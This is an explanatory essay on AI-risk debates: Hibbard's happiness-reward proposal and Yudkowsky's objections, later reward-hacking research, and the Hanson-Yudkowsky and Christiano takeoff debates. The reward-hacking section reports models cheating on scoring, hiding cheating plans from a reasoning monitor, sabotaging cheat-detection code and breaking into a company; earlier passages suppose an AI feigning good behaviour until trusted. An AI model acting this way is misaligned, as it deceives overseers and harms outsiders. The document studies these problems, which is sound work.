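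Yudkowsky wrote these posts to teach readers how to admit that they are wrong, which is easier to teach through a story with one enormous mistake and one moment of recognition. He warned them that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that he could hardly bear to read his old work. One reader who remembered the period placed the change about a year earlier.

Yudkowsky's writing from the time supports much of his account. He was in as much of a hurry as he says, and his 1998 essay does raise the idea that life might be meaningless. The minus signs in *Creating Friendly AI* fit his recollection that in 2001 he was still repeating the case against restricting technology.

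The memoir's account of how lightly he took safety in 2001 is less convincing. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences, and that what was at stake was "simply, the future of humanity". He did not present safety as a precaution against something unlikely, though he may still have thought failure improbable. By June 2001 he already believed that whether an AI was benevolent would depend on how people designed it. In late 2002 he became convinced that his old design would have been fatal, and gave up the plan to start building. His beliefs thus seem to have changed over about two years, and only the change of plan was sudden. The institute dates its own shift of focus to about 2003.

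### Those who stayed hopeful

On 15 June 2002, a few months before the break he later described, Yudkowsky attacked Kurzweil on the SL4 list. Goertzel had written there that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity, partly to nudge it in a better direction. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it, and called him "a man with an idea" and his own group "people with a cause". He argued that if people's actions could make the singularity go better, it might go badly without them, and that Kurzweil treated any such possibility as a weakness in his case. Yudkowsky had once asked Kurzweil why machines that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on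 a chip, to stay on course.

Yudkowsky's criticism was partly unfair, because Kurzweil had told Joy that he supported narrow bans and better defences, which are both ways of steering technology. The criticism applies better to Kurzweil's forecasts, in which superhuman machines arrive on schedule whatever anyone does and then barely change the rest of the timeline. It also resembles Vinge's comment, four years earlier, that Yudkowsky had made the singularity sound both good and inevitable.

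In mid-2002 Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both still wanted the singularity to come, but they differed over whether to work for it or wait for it. Yudkowsky's complaint did not yet reflect alarm, and one of his charges was that Kurzweil wasn't using his money to make the singularity come sooner. He thought Kurzweil's publicity probably did more good than harm, and he said that Kurzweil was not a bad person.

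More has stayed hopeful as well. The listing for his newsletter, *more thoughts*, promises "positive views of the future" and opposes "fearmongering". He also announced a discussion of superintelligence for January 2026, with a statement from Kurzweil. Someone persuaded by his argument at the symposium could accept everything Yudkowsky had learned about goals and still not be alarmed. If a superintelligence needs money, partners and years of experiments, people will have time to notice that its goals are bad, and other powerful agents will be able to oppose it. Yudkowsky had expected since the 1990s that the first superintelligence would transform the world within a year. That speed had been the most exciting part of his forecast while he trusted the machine's goals, but once he stopped trusting them, it meant there would be no time to correct anything that went wrong.

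## Would a machine trained to make people happy turn out safe?

Once Yudkowsky had decided that a machine would not discover good goals by itself, he needed to know how its makers could supply them. Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, had already published a proposal to train a machine to recognise human happiness, then reward a more capable machine for producing it. The two men argued about this for years, mostly on mailing lists, and people still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's objection was right.

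### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard described the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in a computer graphics magazine. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon after. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, did not reassure him. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted instead to give machines emotions, meaning built-in values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest as the machine learns.

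Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into a more capable machine as its source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would treat those predictions as rewards.

Hibbard saw that a badly chosen reward could kill people. If three people's happiness is 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, and it rises to 9 if the third person dies. He therefore warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, and used a mother who values each of her children as his model. He also ruled out giving the machine any values in its own interest. But these precautions all depend on the machine actually measuring happiness, an assumption Yudkowsky attacked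 two years later during an argument about politics.

### The argument over regulation

Joy had wanted to ban intelligent machines, but Hibbard thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. He thought they would support safety rules like those for cars and household chemicals. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines did not include such rules. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get friendliness right.

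Hibbard replied that the companies and governments that owned the machines, rather than the researchers, would choose the machines' values. The dangerous systems would run on computers costing $5 billion, he argued, and their owners would want profits or military power. He called for a public movement to make these owners serve everyone, and for an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so owners could define them to suit themselves.

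Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that people who tried to build a machine to serve themselves would fail, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said". Anyone who knew how to give a machine a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would want anything "so small and mean". He listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all, including that AI would improve gradually, without a hard takeoff, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

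The point about inspection is serious, but the point about accidents is not an argument against regulation, since governments regulate cars largely because of accidents. Hibbard was right that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky had warned in the same message that people with enough computing power might create AI without understanding it, and large language models show that he was largely right. He was less accurate in predicting that only people with a deep theory could get a machine to do as they wished. Companies have trained language models to follow instructions fairly well without such a theory, so it matters whose instructions the models follow.

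### Mannequins and smiling faces

By the end of May 2003, Yudkowsky was saying that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's own design. He wrote on SL4 that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and gestures could get its reward from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with them.

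Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world, in which happiness went with family life, adequate food, freedom and meaningful work. A baby first values warmth, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich set of values about its mother. He said he responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

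This is Hibbard's best argument, because it describes a real learner that starts with crude rewards and comes to care about another person. But people also become addicted to drugs while knowing well what the drugs will do to them. Even in humans, learning does not reliably improve on crude rewards, and Hibbard did not say what would make it do so in his machine.

In a draft chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 column and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He illustrated the danger with a story, which he retold in *Magical Categories* (2008) while admitting that it might not be true. In the story, US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classifies another 100 photographs, but the Pentagon finds that it does no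 better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network has learned to recognise the weather.

Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that the chapter ignored his newer work. In his 2004 design, the recogniser was no longer fixed. One set of processes would keep learning to recognise happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and another would learn to produce the happiness that the first recognised. In his blunter public answer, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

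Yudkowsky replied that "the AI *is* the code", and that nobody hands it the code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing.

### A recogniser with one bad score

Suppose engineers train a recogniser to score whatever it observes from 0 to 1, and they reward a machine according to the score. A happy person scores 0.95 and an unhappy person 0.10. An artificial pattern that nobody thought to include in the training examples scores 0.99. While the machine is too weak to make the pattern, the best score it can get is 0.95, so it makes people happy and the engineers' tests all go well. Once it can make the pattern, it does so to get 0.99.

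Suppose the machine also understands people perfectly. It knows that the pattern is not a person, that nobody is any happier and that the engineers would be horrified. It still chooses the pattern, because it takes the action with the highest score and the pattern scores 0.99. Its understanding may even make matters worse. As a reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out, a machine that understood its situation early would have a strong motive to behave well until its programmers trusted it.

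The recogniser in this example could be right about everything the engineers have shown it. But the machine searches for the highest score it can find anywhere, so a single mistake by the recogniser about something the machine could make can outweigh a million correct answers.

Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence, or even an ordinary neural network, could tell a smiley from a human smile, because the two pictures are different. But the pictures alone don't determine which of them ought to count as happiness. *Magical Categories* considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Every way of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts, and a vast number of them fit any realistic set of labelled photographs. Some of these concepts include molecular smileys and some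 exclude them, and which one the machine learns depends on how its learning method generalizes beyond those photographs.

The arithmetic proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to cats, and neural networks learn to recognise cats from a limited number of photographs. They can do this because their learning methods favour some concepts heavily over others. Hibbard relied on something similar when he appealed to the broad consensus among people about what words mean. He wrote that an intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". But engineers can reward agreement only if they can detect it, and a machine might fake agreement as easily as happiness. Yudkowsky imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the revised recogniser might still score at 0.99 even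 if it gave the smiley pattern only 0.02.

Yudkowsky also argued that the machine would be unsafe even if it recognised human smiles perfectly. In his example, a superintelligence would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. It would have learned exactly what its makers taught it, but they taught it about smiles when they cared about happiness.

Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. The tank network failed because it never learned what its makers meant, and Hibbard was right to call that a failure of intelligence. The smiley machine may accurately represent what its makers meant but be rewarded for something else. Yudkowsky used the first failure to illustrate the second, so Hibbard could reasonably think that a more intelligent machine would avoid both.

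### What Hibbard conceded

By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 column, though he was not sure it would inevitably turn out unfriendly. He returned to the question in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence was intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation".

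Hibbard then argued, more persuasively, that a machine could combine people's values quite imperfectly and still avoid human extinction, because reasonable people agree that extinction would be about the worst possible outcome. Muehlhauser replied that somebody would first have to tell the machine what counts as a human. He asked, for example, whether people with heavily augmented brains would count. He also pointed out that a future in which humans survive could still be terrible. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

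In September 2012, Hibbard published a short note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. His error was overlooking that an AI rewarded for people's satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with identifying the general problem. He still thought the argument about smiley faces was wrong, but said it was now moot.

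Hibbard's concession was bigger than he made it sound. Modifying people, like making mannequins, would be an easy way to get a high score without doing what the makers wanted. Yudkowsky's 2003 message about the mannequins had also mentioned a happiness drug.

Hibbard had begun trying to close such gaps before he wrote the note. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he tried to stop machines from deceiving themselves. A machine rewarded for what its camera records could deceive itself by holding a picture of a happy face in front of the camera. Hibbard proposed that the machine should instead score the state of the world, as described by its own model. The model would include both the picture and the unhappy person behind it, so the trick would score badly.

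In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard proposed having the machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. People today would object to a future in which a machine had rewired them to be content, even though the rewired people would not. This removes the incentive to rewire people that Hibbard had found in 2012, if the machine can work out what people today would think. It also risks holding future people to values they have good reason to outgrow, and the book discusses how a system might adapt as human values change.

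Hibbard kept the main idea of his 2001 column, that machines should learn human values because nobody could write them down accurately as rules. In a 2016 entry in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his work, he also wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

Hibbard's relations with the institute improved a good deal. In 2006 he had accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, and Yudkowsky later used him as proof that people need no qualification to talk about AI morality. Yet in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cited Hibbard's work when they described the kind of goal system they had in mind. In December 2012 the institute gave him a prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a conference, and he became one of its research associates. His 2014 book placed Yudkowsky "at the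 forefront" of warning about AIs that follow simple instructions with harmful results. The two sides' positions had become closer, mostly because Hibbard had changed his.

### Loosemore's checking code

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had been on SL4, took up Hibbard's reply in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He suggested that programmers could add checking code to compare the machine's plans with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with people before acting would rewire them before checking.

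A designer could make permission a condition that every plan has to meet, instead of another source of reward. The machine would then discard the plan for the 0.99 pattern before comparing any scores. Somebody would still have to define permission so that the consent of a deceived or frightened programmer didn't count, and the machine would have a reason to look for plans that met the definition but defeated its purpose. Code that checks for permission might work, but it would be a way of solving the control problem, so its possibility doesn't show that the problem was imaginary.

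Loosemore also argued in a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong only because it ranks efficiency above everything else. But a machine that gave efficiency no special weight would still rewire its programmers if that plan scored highest.

His boldest claim was that a superintelligence would make itself safe. It would know that its reasoning was fallible, so it could not consistently treat its conclusions as beyond question. He expected it to notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context. But he confused an error in the machine's beliefs with an error in its goal. The machine might doubt that the pattern scores 0.99, and check. If the score is right, it has no mistaken belief to correct. The engineers made the mistake when they chose the reward, and the machine can know this without having any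 reason to correct it.

Loosemore made a stronger point when he said that the alarmed assumed one particular kind of machine, which reasons from explicit statements and maximises a number. Nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of that kind. The only existing general intelligences were people, and he thought their behaviour came from many weak influences acting together. Language models resemble people in this respect more than they resemble the machine the alarmed assumed. But people often understand what others want and do something else, so a mind of this kind can still have the wrong goals.

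### Language models as judges of value

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, reopened the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute, by then called MIRI, should consider the control problem easier than they once did. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, generally did what people intended, even when their literal words allowed other readings, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

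Barnett argued that GPT-4's answers distinguished good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an average person's, so its makers might use it, or a successor, to score outcomes for another machine. He maintained that MIRI had once thought it hard both to obtain such a scoring function and to make a machine care about it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs never to understand them.

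According to Barnett, MIRI usually answered that the argument had always been about making an AI care. He quoted the institute's technical agenda, which used contraception to illustrate the difference between knowing a purpose and caring about it. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction do not start to disapprove of contraceptives.

The old texts support Barnett's version of the history. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because training examples cannot fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language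 so early. But Yudkowsky never thought communication was the only problem. He also wrote in *Magical Categories* that a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would be disastrous.

Readers who replied to Barnett disagreed about how much this mattered. One could barely see why a model's skill at ethical questions was relevant if nobody had thought understanding ethics was the hard part. Another agreed that opinion had shifted, and wrote that in about 2007 people had thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, which was no help because the superintelligence would kill them. A third argued that the harder a machine searches for high scores, the more exactly people need to specify what they want.

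The third reply is the most persuasive. A language model used in place of the happiness recogniser would probably give the smiley pattern a very low score. The machine would then search for something the language model overrated, perhaps a convincing but false report that everyone was happy. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and he may be right for ordinary decisions. But people can also be wrong about a report designed to deceive them.

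### Reward hacking since 2025

Later experiments tested whether language models that know what people want will do it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation, and o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already worked out instead of doing the calculation. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, and in less than 1 percent at a larger set of tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour was what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

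Hibbard had expected a capable machine to tell the real thing from a fake, and o3 could do so but produced the fake anyway. This is strong evidence that understanding the difference is not enough. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because METR caught the cheating and developers can repair a faulty test. Reward hacking can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

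Training a model to stop cheating can also go wrong. Researchers at OpenAI had a second model read the written reasoning of a model in training, and penalised the model in training when it planned to cheat. They reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, also from 2025, that when this pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. It had learned to get a good score from the second model, which was itself a recogniser.

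An Anthropic experiment, reported in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, fits neither Hibbard's picture nor Yudkowsky's very well. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12 percent of trials it sabotaged code meant to help detect cheating. When the researchers added a few words of instruction during training to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Hibbard was right that a learner can develop much more elaborate values than its simple rewards would suggest, though in this case the new values were harmful.

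## Would AI progress be smooth or sudden?

Developers can repair a faulty reward if they notice the fault while the machine is still weak enough to correct. The time they have to do so depends on how quickly machines improve as they approach and pass human level. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast that improvement would be on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

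Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that somebody should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. His estimate of Yudkowsky's view was cautious. About two weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local jump in ability was likely at some point, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

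### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson argued from economic history that growth has run at a steady rate for very long periods, and that a few times something new has raised the rate enormously. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Another speed-up as large as the one farming brought would cut the doubling time to about three weeks. Hanson expected a transition lasting a few years at most, after which output would double somewhere between weekly and monthly.

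Hanson thought the economy might come to double every month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but he doubted that one project would capture the growth. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread among many peoples, which he thought happened mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Companies also buy from one another, share technical standards and copy what works. He expected many AI projects to trade improvements in the same way and to grow together.

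He also thought that ability came mostly from accumulated content, citing the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules for making discoveries but eventually ran out of useful revisions. Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In his next project, Cyc, people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. If Lenat was right, no single discovery could suddenly make a machine intelligent. Hanson later compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because its inhabitants get a vast number of details right, and that nobody worries that a group with a brilliant theory of cities will build one that overwhelms all the others.

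Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do, and he expected it to do almost nothing. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. Language models have since supported part of each man's argument. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but engineers supplied it by applying a general learning method to ordinary text, without anyone typing in the facts one by one.

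The growth modes are weaker evidence than their neat pattern suggests. The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found the data set too small and saw too little of a mechanism to explain why the pattern should continue. Hanson himself thought there was a 25–50% chance that it would not.

### Yudkowsky's self-improving machine

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extending the trend in economic growth past the point where its cause would change. Natural selection had produced human brains, and those brains had produced science and technology, but nobody had yet used technology to redesign the brain. Past growth therefore showed what happens when brains stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be using technology to improve the intelligence that produces technology.

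For example, someone might ask an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI would treat this as an ordinary programming problem. But if its own memory used the old algorithm, it could install the new one and become better at solving the next problem, which might also concern its own design.

Yudkowsky expected general insights to matter more than stored facts. Calculus, for instance, made many physics problems easier at once. Evolution has no insights and only tries small changes to what already exists, yet it produced human intelligence without needing ever more time for each step. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Yudkowsky inferred that evolution had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and that a few late changes to a mind might make a very large difference. He called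 this only a light suggestion, since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many complicated changes to accumulate.

A machine could also expand much faster than a brain. Brains in the human lineage grew about fivefold in five million years, while a program might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into badly defended ones. Even a machine that had been improving slowly might speed up after gaining that much hardware.

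Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method as much as to his conclusion. He said anyone can invent a new theory, and people should test theories on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Economists had tested Hanson's ideas about growth for decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had used. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence from ideas tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict it. Häggström enjoyed Yudkowsky's argument but had a nagging feeling that it resembled a favourite argument of pseudoscientists, that people laughed at Galileo too. Unprecedented things do happen, as the rise of humans shows, but most predictions of them are still wrong.

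### Douglas Engelbart's team

Hanson's past example of a small group using its tools to improve its tools was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of designing computer systems. In 1968 he demonstrated a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. His team understood what computers could do long before most people did, and spent years building tools to help it build better ones.

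Hanson argued that if that kind of feedback lets a small team race ahead of the world, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance of doing so. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

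Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback had been too weak. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a researcher 20 percent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is struggling with a typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, because the hard part happens in the brain, which his software could not change. Engelbart's team also depended on other people's inventions. If it made only 1 percent of the progress it used, a 50 percent improvement in its own work would speed up the total by half a percent. Yudkowsky compared this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code may make it 50 percent faster, but the faster version is no better at finding improvements, so the process stops there.

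Häggström wasn't sure that this settled the matter. He supposed that writing might take up 2 percent of research and an AI's own thinking 90 percent, and asked whether the feedback from improving that thinking wouldn't also fade once everything else became the bottleneck. Arithmetic supports his doubt. If a laboratory could do 2 percent of its work instantly, it would finish about 1.02 times as fast as before. If it could do 90 percent instantly, it would finish ten times as fast. Going any faster would require speeding up the remaining tenth, which might include running experiments and waiting for equipment.

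Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence that weak feedback dies away, which Yudkowsky accepted, but poor evidence about a machine that does most of the research itself. It still supports Hanson on one point, because even a team with a long head start got most of what it needed from outside.

### The mathematics of self-improvement

A simple equation separates the possibilities:

dI/dt = kI^p

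Here I is the system's intelligence, t is time, and dI/dt is how fast intelligence is growing. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent p sets how much greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, it doesn't help, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If p is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which produces ordinary exponential growth. If p is 2, such a system improves four times as fast.

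With k = 1 and I = 1 at the start, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1 and 1/(1 − t) for p = 2. They give these values:

| p | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 0.9 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 |

When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation would stop applying before then, but that might happen only after the system had become far more capable than people.

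Yudkowsky gave an example of this, though he called it unrealistic. Suppose that computer speed doubles every 18 months, and that the engineers who design the chips are themselves software running on the latest chips. After the first 18 months the engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, and the one after that takes four and a half. The infinite series of doublings would fit into three years. If s is the speed of the chips, ordinary exponential progress means that s grows at a rate proportional to s. Engineers who also think at speed s multiply that rate by s again, which makes it proportional to s², the case where p = 2.

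Hanson pointed out that growth need not accelerate just because each improvement encourages the next, since an improvement may help too little to offset the next one being harder. In terms of the equation, he thought p might well be 1 or less. He also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest economic models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would stall. But he wrote that once people connected the output of such a process back to its input, it should "either flatline or blow up". He thought a soft takeoff was unlikely because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

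That claim is too strong. Growth neither stops nor explodes for any p between 0 and 1, which is a wide range. Even a value above 1 may not look dramatic for some time. If p is 1.1, I reaches only 2.6 at t = 0.9, barely more than in the exponential case, and the explosion comes at t = 10. Yudkowsky's better argument was about k. Machines that think much faster than people might move quickly along whatever curve they are on, so even growth with a modest p could look sudden to us.

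### Whether the gains stay inside one project

Knowing p would not have ended the argument, because Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would benefit. Suppose one project starts with I = 1 and a rival with I = 0.9, and each keeps its improvements to itself. If p is 1, the leader always stays 11 percent ahead. If p is 2, the leader is at 10 and the rival at 4.7 when t = 0.9, and the leader is at 100 and the rival at 8.3 when t = 0.99. But if the rival can copy each improvement soon after the leader makes it, both grow explosively together. So p could be 2 and Hanson could still be right that no single project takes over.

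Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting that improvements to one AI would not readily spread to others. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs, and their makers rarely bought ready-made knowledge for them. Two programs shown the same apple would represent it in different internal codes. A machine could alter its own code more easily than it could sell the alteration to a machine with a different design. He also doubted that the future would contain many specialised AIs that matched a person's abilities only collectively. A machine that could do biological research as people do would need abilities useful for many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make other things.

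He was largely right about generality, since the same language model can write software, translate and discuss biology. He was much less accurate in predicting that sharing would be hard. Most leading language models have similar designs, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to modify. One model can also learn from text that another has written, even if their internal codes differ. Several companies have competed for the lead for years, and none has moved far ahead of the others.

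Yudkowsky had also written down what he expected not to happen. In one scenario, programmers pushed an AI that did little to modify itself up to the human level and somewhat beyond, and it kept improving smoothly without ever setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought programmers might push a machine smoothly to average human ability, but he considered this less likely than his main scenario and said it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". The development of language models has looked a good deal like that so far.

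Yudkowsky defended himself in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *3rd discussion* records partly in summaries that Yudkowsky had not checked. Ngo argued that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, had made self-improvement less important than Yudkowsky expected. He said Yudkowsky had relied on one powerful idea and overlooked how messy it would become in practice. In Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement. This is partly fair, since in 2008 he allowed that AI might get there another way. But his main scenario then was a machine that began below its programmers' level and improved itself to the level of a very smart human.

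### The stage debate and AlphaGo Zero

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference entry by Dai and Crowley with the same title as the book, records that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. It concerned only the size of the lead, not p. By Hanson's account, the audience narrowly favoured Yudkowsky beforehand and was almost evenly divided afterwards. Hanson had persuaded more people, but he put little weight on this because the side with the less familiar view often gains in such votes.

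Neither man persuaded the other, which bothered them both. They knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people who know each other's estimates of a probability must end up with the same estimate. Häggström was less troubled, because the theorem assumes that both people had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence, and he saw no good reason why they must.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple learning method had done better without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow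 task. Computer scientists had long been producing general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and he thought a general intelligence would need a great many such tools, so one more impressive tool hardly changed his estimate.

The result counts against the view that expertise must come from stored human knowledge, at least in Go. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games in three days, far more than the number of experiments a biologist could run in that time. AlphaGo Zero also became better at Go without becoming better at designing learning programs, so it isn't evidence about p. Nor does it show that one project would keep its lead, since outsiders used DeepMind's published description to build very strong Go programs within about a year.

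### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano also took the danger of losing control seriously, but he expected progress to be more continuous than Yudkowsky did. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any past growth in world output.

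Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That AI will already be very valuable, so companies will use it widely and invest heavily in improving it, leaving few easy gains for a later project to discover by surprise. He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they might have been only a few changes away from being much better at it. AI companies try to make each generation of machines as useful as they can, so fewer small changes should produce such large improvements.

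Yudkowsky replied that some inventions are of little use until they cross a threshold. He thought people could usually fit a smooth curve to past progress, but that this did not help them predict when an important ability would appear. He also expected AI to have little effect on the economy before it became dangerous, because regulation would hold back its use. In *3rd discussion* he put this in an extreme form: "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, so the forecast has failed unless he meant commercial use on a much larger scale. He was more accurate in saying that he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, since companies could release them without anyone's permission.

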